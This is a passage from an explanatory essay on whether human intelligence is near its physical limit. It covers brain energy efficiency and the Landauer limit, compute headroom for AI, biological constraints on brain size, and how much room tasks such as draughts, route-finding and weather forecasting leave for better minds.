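Cannell has also made the most detailed argument that the brain is already close to the practical limit of energy efficiency. He thinks the usual comparison with Landauer is unfair to the brain, because a bit that uses only the Landauer energy is useless. Heat can flip a bit by accident, and if the bit is held in place by an energy E, the chance of this is about

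e^(−E / kT).

When E equals kT ln 2, the chance is exactly one half, so the bit's value is random. At one electronvolt, about 50 times the Landauer energy, the chance is well below one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵).

Next he counts the wiring. A brain contains about a million kilometres of fibres, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, and the average fibre carries about ten bits per second. He argues that an ordinary wire loses roughly one reliable bit's worth of energy for every nanometre the signal travels. That comes to

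10 × 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt.

Finally, Cannell counts the work at the synapses. A synapse scales an incoming signal up or down, which is a kind of multiplication. To do this about as precisely as an 8-bit number allows, it has to move about 100,000 charged particles, because with fewer, random variation would obscure the signal. Moving that many takes about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second need between 0.1 and 1 watt. Cannell estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts for computing, and concludes that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the best any conventional machine of its kind could do.

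Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. He and Cannell disagree mostly about which limit to use. A reliable bit needs a large store of energy, but in principle a machine can recover all but kT ln 2 of it when it erases the bit. Physics also sets no minimum on the energy needed to move a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and light and superconducting wires can carry signals with little loss. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally need not erase more than about 16 bits, which at the Landauer limit would use about 20,000 times less energy than Cannell's figure for a synapse.

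Cannell replies that these savings need technology that hardly anyone is developing, and that real digital multipliers contain thousands of switches and the wires between them. He says he only ever meant conventional computers. His limit is therefore a design limit, though an unusually broad one, covering both brains and ordinary chips. Evolution could plausibly have come close to it. Wolpert, in his conversation with Open Philanthropy, says that because brains use so much energy, we should presume that evolution has made them highly efficient. For example, evolution may be unable to make the narrowest nerve fibres any thinner, because random noise would start to corrupt the signal.

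### More than 20 watts

Even if no machine can beat the brain's efficiency, a machine can use more power. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes current investment in AI sites that use a gigawatt, as much power as 50 million brains.

Suppose Cannell is right, and engineers build a machine that is exactly as efficient as a brain but thinks 10,000 times as fast. A brain uses 20 watts, so the machine would need 200 kilowatts, about the output of a powerful car engine. Cannell points out that a faster brain would overheat, and this machine would too if it had to fit in a skull, but it can be much larger. To think that fast, it needs signals to cross it in 125 nanoseconds, a ten-thousandth of the time they take to cross a brain. Light travels about 37 metres in that time, so the parts could fill a large hall, with plenty of space for cooling.

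This shows that the brain's efficiency doesn't limit speed superintelligence, though it doesn't show how to build one. Cannell agrees that speed is probably the biggest advantage digital minds will have. He uses his argument mainly against the idea that an AI could improve itself enormously overnight by rewriting its own program on the same hardware.

### How much computing is left?

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much further AI could improve. It uses a measure called *effective compute*, which counts better software as well as additional computing power. If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the computing, effective compute has risen tenfold.

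| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 13 | Algorithms can learn far more efficiently than a person |
| Chips of the present kind | about 2 | A 200-fold gain remains, as the research group Epoch AI estimated |
| Chips near the Landauer limit | about 6 in total | Each operation erases about ten bits |
| More chips, powered on Earth | about 5 | AI's share of electricity grows 100-fold, and solar panels multiply the total by 3,000 |
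| More chips, powered from space | about 9 more | Solar panels capture everything the Sun emits |

The estimate for chips comes closest to a calculation from physics. At room temperature, one joule can erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits. If each operation erases ten bits, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Present chips perform about 10¹³, so they could improve by a factor of three million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Reversible computing could raise the limit.

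The estimate for software is much less certain. It assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, based on Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ per second over a billion seconds, or about 30 years. Davidson and colleagues compared this with a future AI model that they expected to need 10²⁹ operations in training. If the model's operations are as useful as the brain's, a program that learned as efficiently as a person would need five orders of magnitude fewer operations than the model. If the brain instead performs 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ operations per second, the difference is seven or three orders of magnitude, respectively.

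Davidson and colleagues added between 4 and 12 more orders of magnitude to these five, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution may have missed better ways to learn. That gives a range of 9 to 17, with 13 in the middle. The two ends differ by a factor of 100 million. No law of physics implies any number in this range, so "physical limit" is a misleading name for a guess about algorithms. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and say they have limited confidence in its methods.

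Without power from space, the estimates add up to 24 orders of magnitude of room for growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute now grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, growth would use up all 24 orders in 24 years.

### Limits of chips and budgets

Sceptics who cite physics against much more intelligent machines usually mean the limits of present technology. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence would need far more energy than industrial society can supply. They calculate its power by multiplying four numbers:

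- 12 watts, for one human brain
- 2.7 × 10¹⁴, for how much more energy computers need to do the same work
- 8 million, for the number of brains whose combined planning it would have to match
- 3, for how far it would have to surpass them, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's

The estimated power requirement is about 8 × 10²² watts, tens of billions of times the generating capacity of the United States. In an optimistic version of the estimate, the machine has to surpass only one brain and runs a thousand times more efficiently, but it still needs 10¹³ watts, about eight times US capacity.

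The second number matters most. It comes from a very detailed simulation of part of a mouse's brain, in which a supercomputer using 270 kilowatts took just over eight hours to simulate one second of activity in ten million neurons. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation would need 2.7 gigawatts and still run about 29,000 times too slowly. Stiefel and Coggan multiply by 300,000 to account for the slowness, and they overstate the ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to 12 watts by a factor of four. With both figures corrected, their optimistic case needs about 2.3 × 10¹¹ watts, which is a fifth of American capacity rather than eight times that capacity.

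A larger problem is that they equate the computation needed to simulate a brain's chemistry with the computation needed to think. The Landauer limit gives a good reason to doubt this. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation would perform about 4 × 10²³ operations for each second of brain activity. A real brain has enough energy for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, so even if each operation took only one erasure, it could perform at most about one in 60 of them. Unless the brain computes almost reversibly, nearly all of the simulation's arithmetic models molecules rather than reproducing calculations the brain performs. Kaplan made a similar point to Open Philanthropy. He thought the limit was little help in estimating how much the brain computes, but useful as an argument against the view that a machine would need a detailed biophysical simulation to match it.

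Stiefel and Coggan's "hard limit" applies to silicon chips used in a particularly wasteful way. They don't claim that superintelligence is impossible in principle, and they suggest that machines made of organic molecules, arranged somewhat like living tissue, might be efficient enough.

The AI researcher Tim Dettmers made a stronger case in his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He argues that moving information takes more time and energy as distance increases, and that chips have already made their largest one-off gains, such as doing arithmetic with shorter numbers. He also argues that each further step of progress in AI takes many times the resources of the one before. He expected companies to be able to keep scaling up for only another year or two. Dan Fu, who also works on efficient computing, replied that large training runs use only a fraction of the arithmetic their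 chips can do. He added that, at any given time, the newest models were trained on older and smaller groups of chips than those being installed.

Fu's reply shows that the limit was further away than Dettmers thought, but it doesn't answer his point about rising costs. If every step needs ten times as much computing as the last, getting five times as much computing from existing chips isn't enough for even one more step. Dettmers could be right that progress on this kind of hardware will become unaffordable, even though physics allows much better machines.

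*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) observes that power, cooling, networks and data centres take time to build, and that they may also hold AI back well before any fundamental limit does. In one of its scenarios, the available computing is only twice what human-level AI needs, and this shortage lengthens the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. Such shortages matter a great deal for forecasts of the next decade, but they have no bearing on whether human intelligence is near the physical peak, because larger budgets and new chips can ease them, unlike a physical limit such as the speed of light.

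### Room for computing and room for intelligence

A kilogram of ordinary matter might perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second, 25 orders of magnitude more than the brain's 10¹⁵. None of the formulas above contains a term for intelligence, so this gap does not show that a mind could be 10²⁵ times as intelligent, though that is the most common misreading. On Carlsmith's figure, present chips drawing a gigawatt could do as much arithmetic in one second as a brain does in nearly four months, but they would discover nothing if they spent that second counting upwards.

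Genewein and colleagues point out that adding computing power to a crude search fails in nearly every realistic problem. In chess, for example, a vast increase lets a program look only a few moves further ahead. Most progress has come from better search methods, such as learning which moves to ignore. They also note that running more copies of a system doesn't make any one copy more intelligent, although a well-organised group of copies might achieve much more.

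How much intelligence extra computing adds is therefore an open question, and the possible answers are very far apart. Suppose better chips and software raise effective compute by 19 orders of magnitude. If ability rises in proportion to computing, it grows by a factor of 10¹⁹. If each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount of ability, much as Elo ratings rise with the logarithm of playing strength, ability grows by 19 equal steps. Whether that is a lot depends on the size of each step, which the limits of physics don't determine.

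If Cannell is right, the brain has little room to become more energy-efficient, but the way it computes could still improve a great deal. People whose brains all use about 20 watts differ greatly in what they can work out, so the same amount of computing can clearly support better or worse thinking. Treating a limit on energy efficiency as a limit on intelligence can therefore make human intelligence look closer to its peak than it is.

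Still, the limits make it hard to defend the view that people are at the physical peak of intelligence. That would be true only if extra computing stopped improving thought at about the amount a brain can do, and there is no physical reason to expect that. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AIs working together. They also say we can't tell from the known limits whether such a system could cure ageing or restore the climate. One difficulty is that many experiments can't be sped up. To a mind that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, a ten-year medical trial would seem to last 100,000 years.

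## What limits brains

Physics allows far more computing than a brain performs, but an animal can use very little of what physics allows. Its brain has to grow from a single cell, fit on top of a body and run on whatever food the body can find. The peak of intelligence in brains depends on these demands.

In *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011), the science journalist Douglas Fox asked neuroscientists what limits brains. The obvious ways to improve a brain are to add neurons, connect them better, shrink them or make them fire more often. The researchers expected each of these changes to bring growing drawbacks.

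### Longer distances and more wiring

A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow isn't any smarter. Part of the reason is that a larger body has more skin, muscle and retina to manage. Distance is also a problem, because signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they use more energy and take up more space. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Fox that doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and speeds up its signals by only about 40%. Speed thus rises with the square root of width. Suppose a brain doubles in length, width and height, making its volume eight times as large. To cross it in the same time as before, signals must travel twice as fast, which requires an axon four times as wide, with 16 times the cross-section. The axon is also twice as long, so it fills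 32 times as much space in a brain only 8 times as large.

Axons wrapped in fatty insulation called myelin do better, because their speed rises roughly in proportion to their width. Each would need 8 times the space, the same factor by which the brain grew, so there would still be no room for extra axons to connect the extra neurons.

Those connections are a problem in themselves. If each of U units sends a fibre to every other unit, the number of fibres is

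C = U(U − 1).

If every unit in a network sent a fibre to every other, a thousand units would need 999,000 fibres, and two thousand would need almost four million. Brains avoid this by leaving most pairs unconnected. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, estimates that each small module of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, connects to about a thousand others, so a signal can get from any module to any other in about two steps. Even so, wiring takes up a larger share of bigger brains. White matter, the tissue that contains the long-distance fibres, makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a person's. Hofman's model predicts that it would fill half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres.

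Leaving out long connections may also make a brain think less well. In a 2009 study that Fox describes, people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate areas tended to have higher IQs. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a limit to how much wiring a brain can leave out without impairing thought.

Primates partly escape these problems because most of their neurons stay small as their brains grow. An owl monkey's brain has about twice the mass of a marmoset's and about twice as many neurons, while doubling the mass of a rodent's brain adds only 60% more neurons. According to Fox's updated article, *The Physical Limits to Genius* (Scientific American, 2015), a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. A biologist who had studied only rodents might have concluded that no animal could have 86 billion neurons, the number in a human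 brain, so a limit calculated for one kind of brain may not apply to another.

### Noise in thin axons

Smaller neurons should help by shortening the distances signals travel, and primates seem to have benefited from them already, but thinner axons are less reliable. Axons produce their pulses with *ion channels*, tiny protein valves that let charged particles through the cell's outer membrane. Heat alone can flip a channel open or shut. A stiffer channel would flip by accident less often but take more energy to operate. Neurons use many loose channels, so that one channel's error rarely matters. A thin axon has room for fewer of them, and a single channel opening by accident can set off a false pulse.

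Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin simulated false pulses in axons in 2005. BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* quotes their finding that these pulses become significant, at more than one every 50 seconds, once an axon is thinner than about 0.15 to 0.3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Below that, they multiply rapidly. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) puts the point where communication breaks down at 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. Laughlin gave Fox a higher figure, 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres, which is closer to the thickness at which false pulses become significant.

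Noise also degrades the pulses that carry signals. In a simulated axon 0.2 micrometres wide, fewer than 1% of pulses failed to arrive, but their timing drifted as they travelled. After two millimetres, each pulse carried about 2.6 bits of information instead of 3.5. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

The axons that make local connections in the cortex average about 0.3 micrometres in diameter, and some in the cerebellum average 0.2. The cortical axons could therefore become at most three or four times thinner before they stopped working. At a third of their width they would take up a ninth of the space, but they would be slower and much noisier. These figures come from simulations, because thin axons are hard to record from. Models of squid and rodent axons gave similar results despite the animals' different ion channels and very different body temperatures, so the limit probably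 applies to any axon that works this way.

Neurons can't easily fire more often either. Signalling already accounts for about 80% of the energy the human cortex uses. A neuron can fire 200 times per second, but Hofman cites an estimate that the energy supply allows an average of about seven. If every neuron fired at full speed, signalling would take nearly 30 times as much energy.

The biologist Gerhard Roth gave Fox a different reason to think brains are near their best. Bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, yet the circuits they use for vision, smell, navigation and memory share the same basic arrangement. When separate lines of evolution reach the same solution, there may be little left to improve. But bees and people both have this arrangement, so it evidently allows very different levels of intelligence. Laughlin doubts that brains have a hard limit like the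 speed of light. He expects each improvement to help less than the one before.

### How large a brain could work

Hofman's review gathers several estimates of where extra size would stop helping.

| Brain volume (cubic centimetres) | What the estimate says about it |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | A human brain today |
| 2,800 | Beyond this, deeper folds squeeze the passages between the cortex and the fibres beneath it |
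| about 2,800 | Best size for processing information, according to the engineer Peter Cochrane and colleagues |
| about 3,500 | Beyond this, the growing cortex crowds out the rest of the brain |
| 8,750 | The brain would be nothing but cortex and its wiring |
| at least 14,000 | Heat and energy alone begin to limit size |

Hofman takes 3,500 cubic centimetres as the maximum useful brain volume. The human brain is less than half that size, but he concludes that people have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence because he expects little benefit from further growth. He estimates that modern humans have about two thirds of the maximum processing power, so the best possible brain would have 50% more. Cochrane and colleagues estimate that the human brain is 20 to 30% below the best possible, so it could improve by 25 to 43%.

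Hofman assumes that larger brains would keep the same design, and he extends trends from living primates to a brain two and a half times as large as any of theirs. The result is sensitive to small errors. At his maximum brain volume of 3,575 cubic centimetres, the cortex and its wiring take up 3,209, which leaves 366 for the rest of the brain. If the cortex and wiring actually took up 10% more, almost no space would remain for the rest, and if they took up 10% less, the rest would have nearly twice as much. The model also leaves out new structures, which Hofman accepts could evolve.

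More processing power does not necessarily make a brain proportionally more intelligent. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) reports a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and mental ability among people. Squaring that shows that differences in size account for about 16% of the variation in ability. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) describes *Homo floresiensis*, a human relative about a metre tall that made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, no larger than a great ape's. How a brain is organised matters a great deal, and the estimates in the table do not set a limit on it.

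### Food, birth and childhood

The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight and uses 20% of its energy at rest. In newborns it uses 60 to 65%. Suzana Herculano-Houzel's cell counts show that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. She told Fox that great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and may spend eight hours a day foraging to support their brains and large bodies. She thinks our ancestors could support more neurons only because they learned to cook, which makes far more of the energy in food available. If so, food supply limited primate brains until a new technology, cooking, raised the limit.

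Birth is the most familiar and most disputed limit on brain size. The usual explanation is that upright walking favours a narrow pelvis and intelligence favours a large head, so human births are difficult and heads can't get any larger. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, accept that the birth canal severely limited the size of newborns' heads. Hofman doubts that it limits adult brains, since most of a human brain's growth happens after birth and more of it could happen then.

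Other researchers question whether the conflict exists. In 2012 the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued that human babies are born when they are because their need for energy is about to outgrow what the mother's body can supply. In 2015 Anna Warrener and colleagues found that people with wider hips used no more energy to walk or run. A wider pelvis might have other disadvantages, but saving energy while walking no longer looks like a good explanation for a narrow one. Writers who believe intelligence could go far beyond the human level often cite the birth canal as the accident that stopped brains from growing, but limited food would support their argument better.

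If the brain grows more after birth, childhood lasts longer. Children then have more years in which they could die before having children of their own, and adults have to feed them for longer. Bostrom and Sandberg note that a longer childhood was much riskier for our ancestors than it is now.

### Trade-offs between mental abilities

In 2011, the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why people haven't already evolved better memory or concentration if it is so useful. Small changes to brain chemistry can improve memory in laboratory animals, so evolution could presumably have made such changes. Hills and Hertwig answered that more of a mental ability isn't always better.

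Concentration is their clearest case. Suppose someone solves a problem by trying one idea after another. After t seconds on an idea, he or she has made 1 − e^(−0.6t) units of progress, most of it early on, and switching to a new idea takes 5 seconds. The average progress per second is

(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5).

The rate is highest, at 0.104 units per second, when the person gives up on each idea after about 2.9 seconds. Someone who stays with each idea for 10 seconds makes 0.067 units per second, or 36% less. A drug that improved concentration could therefore make this person worse at the task. Hills and Hertwig cite trials in which stimulants helped people with lower scores but had no effect on people with higher scores, or made them perform worse.

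Improving one ability can also harm another. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii had trouble recognising faces, because he remembered every change of expression as something new.

These are good reasons to doubt that a pill will make healthy people much cleverer. They are weaker evidence that human intelligence is near a peak, because the best amount of concentration depends on the rest of the mind. If the person in the example could switch ideas in one second instead of five, the best time to spend on each would fall to about 1.5 seconds, and progress would more than double, to 0.24 units per second. So even if evolution has tuned the human mind well for its present machinery, that machinery may not be the best possible.

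### When an evolved trait can be improved

Bostrom and Sandberg used the same puzzle to test any proposed improvement to the human body. Its proponents should first explain why people haven't already evolved it. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer: conditions have changed since the trait evolved, people want something different from what evolution favours, or evolution had no way to produce the improvement. If none applies, the change probably has a hidden drawback.

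The best argument that the human brain could be improved is that conditions have changed since it evolved. Doubling the brain's power supply would take another 20 watts, or about 410 kilocalories a day. A forager might have to work hours longer to find that much food in a bad season, but many people today could get it from a large sandwich. Caesarean sections have made large heads less dangerous at birth, and a long childhood is safer than it was. Bostrom and colleagues point out that evolution has had little time to select for skill in mathematics or reading, so fairly small changes to the brain might improve both, though perhaps by weakening the sense of smell or the ability to find one's way by landmarks.

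A mind could also be better at science if it were built for that goal rather than for reproduction. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, and the ability to prove theorems usually isn't one of them. A brain that was better at science but less interested in status or sex would leave fewer descendants, but it would be more useful to someone who wants a disease cured.

The remaining answer, that evolution could not get there, needs more care. Evolution makes small changes to existing bodies, and each changed body has to survive, so it could never have produced a brain with metal wires. But such a brain would not be made purely of neurons, so its possibility has no bearing on where the peak for brains lies. Bostrom and Sandberg also warn that evolution has often achieved with simple materials what engineers still can't.

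Some proposals fail the test. A drug that let people sleep less would give them more time to think, but nobody fully understands what sleep does, so nobody can say whether the reasons for it still apply. Greater intelligence in general does better on the test, because several of the old reasons against it have clearly weakened. A brain made of neurons could therefore probably be better at what people now value, though the test doesn't show how much better.

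### The "stupidest possible" species

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled this niche because we got there first (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*).

Like the commenter who thinks people are only just intelligent enough to take over the world, he has to assume that civilisation began as soon as a species was clever enough. The dates don't fit this very well. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Farming then appeared separately in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, and all those populations probably didn't become clever enough at about the same time. The warmer, steadier climate after the last ice age, along with the long accumulation of tools and knowledge,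 is a better explanation.

*Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* (2020) claims that the average human brain shrank by about 10% over the last 10,000 years, while technology advanced faster than ever. Some anthropologists dispute the shrinkage, but nobody thinks brains grew much in that time. People may therefore have been intelligent enough to build a civilisation long before they did, and a somewhat less intelligent species might have built one too.

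"Stupidest possible" is therefore probably an exaggeration. Even if Bostrom were right that people are near the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation, they could also be near the maximum that neurons allow. If Hofman's estimates are correct, a brain can gain only 50% in processing power, so the minimum and maximum might not be far apart.

### Differences between people

People differ greatly in ability, although their brains are nearly identical in structure. This suggests, but does not prove, that slightly larger changes in structure would take intelligence well beyond that of the most able people.

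Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains what is wrong with this argument. The most capable people may have the same design as everyone else, with fewer faults. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which can barely move. Fixing a broken fuel tank might take an afternoon and make a slow car hundreds of miles an hour faster. This doesn't mean that someone building a first rocket car from scratch can expect the same gain from an afternoon's work, or that the fastest car in the yard is easy to improve.

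Harmful mutations could produce such faults in people. New ones appear in every generation and natural selection removes them slowly, so everybody carries some and a few people carry unusually many. This would produce a range of abilities whether the brain's design was near its limit or far below it. Grace was arguing about how quickly AI would pass through the human range, but the point also means that we can't use the width of that range to estimate how far intelligence could rise above it.

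Twin studies suggest that genes account for about half or more of the differences in adults' intelligence test scores. This effect is spread over a very large number of genetic variants. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues compared the DNA of nearly 270,000 people and found 205 regions linked to intelligence, but a score that combined the effects of many variants predicted only about 5% of the variation between people. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues used data from three million people to predict 12 to 16% of the variation in years of education. Part of that predictive power comes from the families people grow up in rather than their own biology.

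When many genes each have a small effect on intelligence, their combined effect could in theory be very large. Suppose 10,000 places in the genome each have a helpful and an unhelpful version with equal effects, and a coin toss decides which version a person gets at each place. The average person has 5,000 helpful versions, with a standard deviation of √10,000 / 2 = 50, so almost everyone has between 4,800 and 5,200. A person with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average. If genes account for half the variation in IQ, each standard deviation equals about 10.6 points, which would put that person about 1,060 points above average. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hsu used a similar calculation to suggest that people with IQs of around 1,000 might be possible.

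The same calculation for height would add more than six metres to an average adult, whose bones and heart would fail long before they reached that height. Adding up small effects works within the range where researchers measured them, but it may not work far outside that range. An IQ of 1,000 is also meaningless as a rank.

Selective breeding can push a trait far outside its old range, but it can also harm the animal. By 2005, breeders had produced meat chickens more than four times as heavy as birds of the same age from a 1957 breed, and many such birds have weak legs and hearts. Similarly, a person with an unusually good combination of existing genetic variants could probably be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Geneticists can't yet tell whether the improvement would be slight or enormous before something else in the brain failed.

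### Which limits would bind a machine

The limits set by food, birth and childhood apply only to animals. A machine can draw power from the grid, and engineers can copy a trained program in minutes, while raising a person takes twenty years. Neurons also have noisy ion channels, and their axons have to be thicker to carry signals faster. A machine can use light or metal wires instead.

Other constraints apply to both, though usually much less tightly to machines.

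| Constraint | In a brain | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Signals take time | At most about 120 metres per second | Up to the speed of light |
| Small parts are noisy | Axons fail at about 0.1 micrometres | Transistors can be much smaller |
| Signals use energy | About 20 watts, from food | Limited by cost and cooling |
| Connections multiply | Specialised areas with few long links | Specialised parts, for the same reason |
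| Time on one idea is lost to others | One main line of conscious thought | Many copies can try different ideas |

The energy row includes the Landauer limit and Cannell's stricter estimate for ordinary hardware. Noise also affects chips. In 2011 Fox reported that transistors of about 10 nanometres would behave unpredictably, because one stray boron atom could change how they work. Engineers have since reshaped transistors so they depend much less on such atoms. Evolution can't replace the ion channel so easily, because every animal has to stay alive during the change.

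The wiring limit is harder to avoid, because the formula C = U(U − 1) holds whatever the units are made of. A machine the size of a warehouse can't connect every part directly to every other part, so it would probably consist of many specialised sections that share only some of their information. This hardly matters for a problem that divides into independent pieces, but if every part of the problem affects every other, a machine a thousand times larger than a brain might be much less than a thousand times better at solving it.

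## Tasks with little room for improvement

Even a mind much more intelligent than any human's could only draw at noughts and crosses against a careful child. If most of the tasks people care about were like that, human intelligence could be near the usefulness peak, even though physics allows much better minds. To find out, we have to estimate how much each task could be improved beyond the best human performance. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement in the areas that will matter, but calls it an open question.

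### A method for estimating headroom

Grace sorts tasks into kinds that seem to have little headroom and kinds that probably have a lot.

| Kind of task | Example | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| We know the best performance, and people get close to it | Noughts and crosses | Little |
| People already get most of the value | Designing a fork | Little |
| Improvement soon becomes intractable | Long-range weather forecasts | Little |
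| Success means beating an opponent | A court case | A lot |
| Twice as fast is twice as good, and thinking takes up the time | Checking a long proof | A lot |
| Theory suggests that the best performance is far above ours | Chess, perhaps | A lot |
| People use a very inefficient method | Mental arithmetic | A lot |

These categories suggest where to look, and four steps can turn them into an estimate:

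1. Choose a measure of success, and fix how much time and information the performer gets.
2. Find the best human result, and decide whether people may use tools.
3. Put bounds on the ceiling. It must be at least as high as the best result anyone or anything has achieved, and a proof or calculation may show how much higher it could be.
4. Work out what causes the ceiling and whether anything could raise it.

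How much room for improvement a task has can depend on how performance is measured. Grace notes that machines can't solve a Rubik's cube much more reliably than people, so there is almost no room for improvement in reliability. But fast human solvers typically use 50 or more turns, and in 2010 a team of mathematicians and programmers proved that 20 are enough from any starting position. Solving can also be at least 30 times faster, since the fastest people take about three seconds and in 2025 a robot took about a tenth of a second.

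A large improvement in performance may also be worth little. Grace suggests that forks are already 95% as good as they can be. If so, even a perfect designer could raise a fork's value by only about 5%.

### Solved games

Draughts is the best-known difficult game that computers have solved. It has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, far too many to examine one by one. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues first calculated the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, then searched forward from the opening until the important lines of play reached one of those positions. In 2007, after 18 years, they announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

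The best human player was already close to this ceiling. In 1992 the world champion, Marion Tinsley, beat Schaeffer's program by four wins to two, with 33 draws. He lost fewer than ten serious games in over 40 years, so even a perfect opponent would probably have beaten him only occasionally.

However, the solution guarantees only a draw. Several moves in a position may be equally safe against a perfect opponent, while one of them sets a trap that most people fall into. A player who understands people's mistakes could therefore win more often than one who picks any safe move, so there may still be room for improvement against imperfect opponents after a game is solved.

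### Problems that outgrow computers

Suppose a driver has to visit n towns and return home by the shortest route. There are (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, where k! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. For 20 towns that is about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, which a computer checking a billion per second would take about two years to get through. Adding one more town multiplies the time by 20, and 30 towns would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe.

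These figures show only that checking every route is a bad method, though they are often used to argue that some problems are beyond any mind. By 2006 mathematicians had found the shortest route through 85,900 points, and proved it was the shortest, by ruling out huge numbers of routes at once. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every problem of this kind quickly, but nobody has proved it.

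An approximate answer is often good enough. In experiments, people who draw a route by eye through 10 to 20 points come within about 1% of the shortest possible length, and within about 11% for 120 points. A perfect solver would shorten the 120-point route by about a tenth. That might matter a great deal to a delivery company but hardly at all to a tourist.

### Looking further ahead in chess

Chess shows how quickly extra computation can stop buying extra foresight. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line d moves deep has to consider about 35ᵈ positions. (Each player's turn counts as one move.) With a million times more computation, it can look

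log 1,000,000 / log 35 ≈ 3.9 moves

further ahead. Programs improve on this by pruning. Once they find one reply that refutes a move, they needn't check whether another reply is even worse. With ideal pruning, the number of positions falls to roughly its square root, which doubles the depth a program can reach.

| Increase in computation | Extra moves, plain search | Extra moves, ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
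| 1,000 times | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 million times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 10²⁵ times | 16 | 32 |

The last row uses the gap between a brain's estimated computation and what a kilogram of ordinary matter might perform. Even that much extra computation would let plain search look only eight turns further ahead for each player.

Better judgement helps much more. If a player could reliably narrow each position down to three moves worth considering, the same computation that searches all 35 moves to a depth of 8 would reach a depth of about 26. The difficulty is recognising those three moves without discarding the winning one, and a better mind could be better at that.

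Looking a few moves further ahead can also decide a game. If each extra move were worth 100 rating points, an increase that let a program look only eight moves further ahead would put it 800 points above its old version. Its odds of winning would be 100 to 1, so it would beat the old version almost every time.

### Chaos and the weather

Weather forecasts start from slightly inaccurate measurements, and the errors grow because the atmosphere is *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences in its present state lead to large differences later. If errors double every T days, measurements that are F times better keep a forecast useful for an extra

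T × log₂ F days.

If errors double every two days, a thousandfold reduction in the initial error adds about 20 days (2 × 9.97) before the error reaches a given size. Adding another 20 days would require a further thousandfold reduction.

This calculation assumes that small errors double no faster than large ones. In the traditional view, errors about individual clouds grow much faster than errors about whole storm systems, and then spread to larger scales. Each improvement in measurement would then extend the forecast by less than the one before. For example, if the first tenfold improvement added six days and each later one added half as much as the last, the total gain would be 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … days, which stays below 12 however small the remaining errors are.

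Meteorologists have long put the limit for useful weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who used an early model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. It also cites a 2019 estimate that starting measurements ten times better than today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

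Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a program that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that, on 90% of 1,380 measures, the program beat the most accurate conventional systems that produce a single forecast. Vonich and Hakim gave it the best available reconstruction of the weather at a past moment, compared its forecast with what happened, and traced the errors to the starting conditions. They then adjusted those conditions slightly to reduce the errors, and repeated the process over longer and longer periods.

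They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The average squared error ten days ahead fell by 86%, so the typical error shrank by about 63%. In 61 cases they made the adjustments over 32 days, and those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

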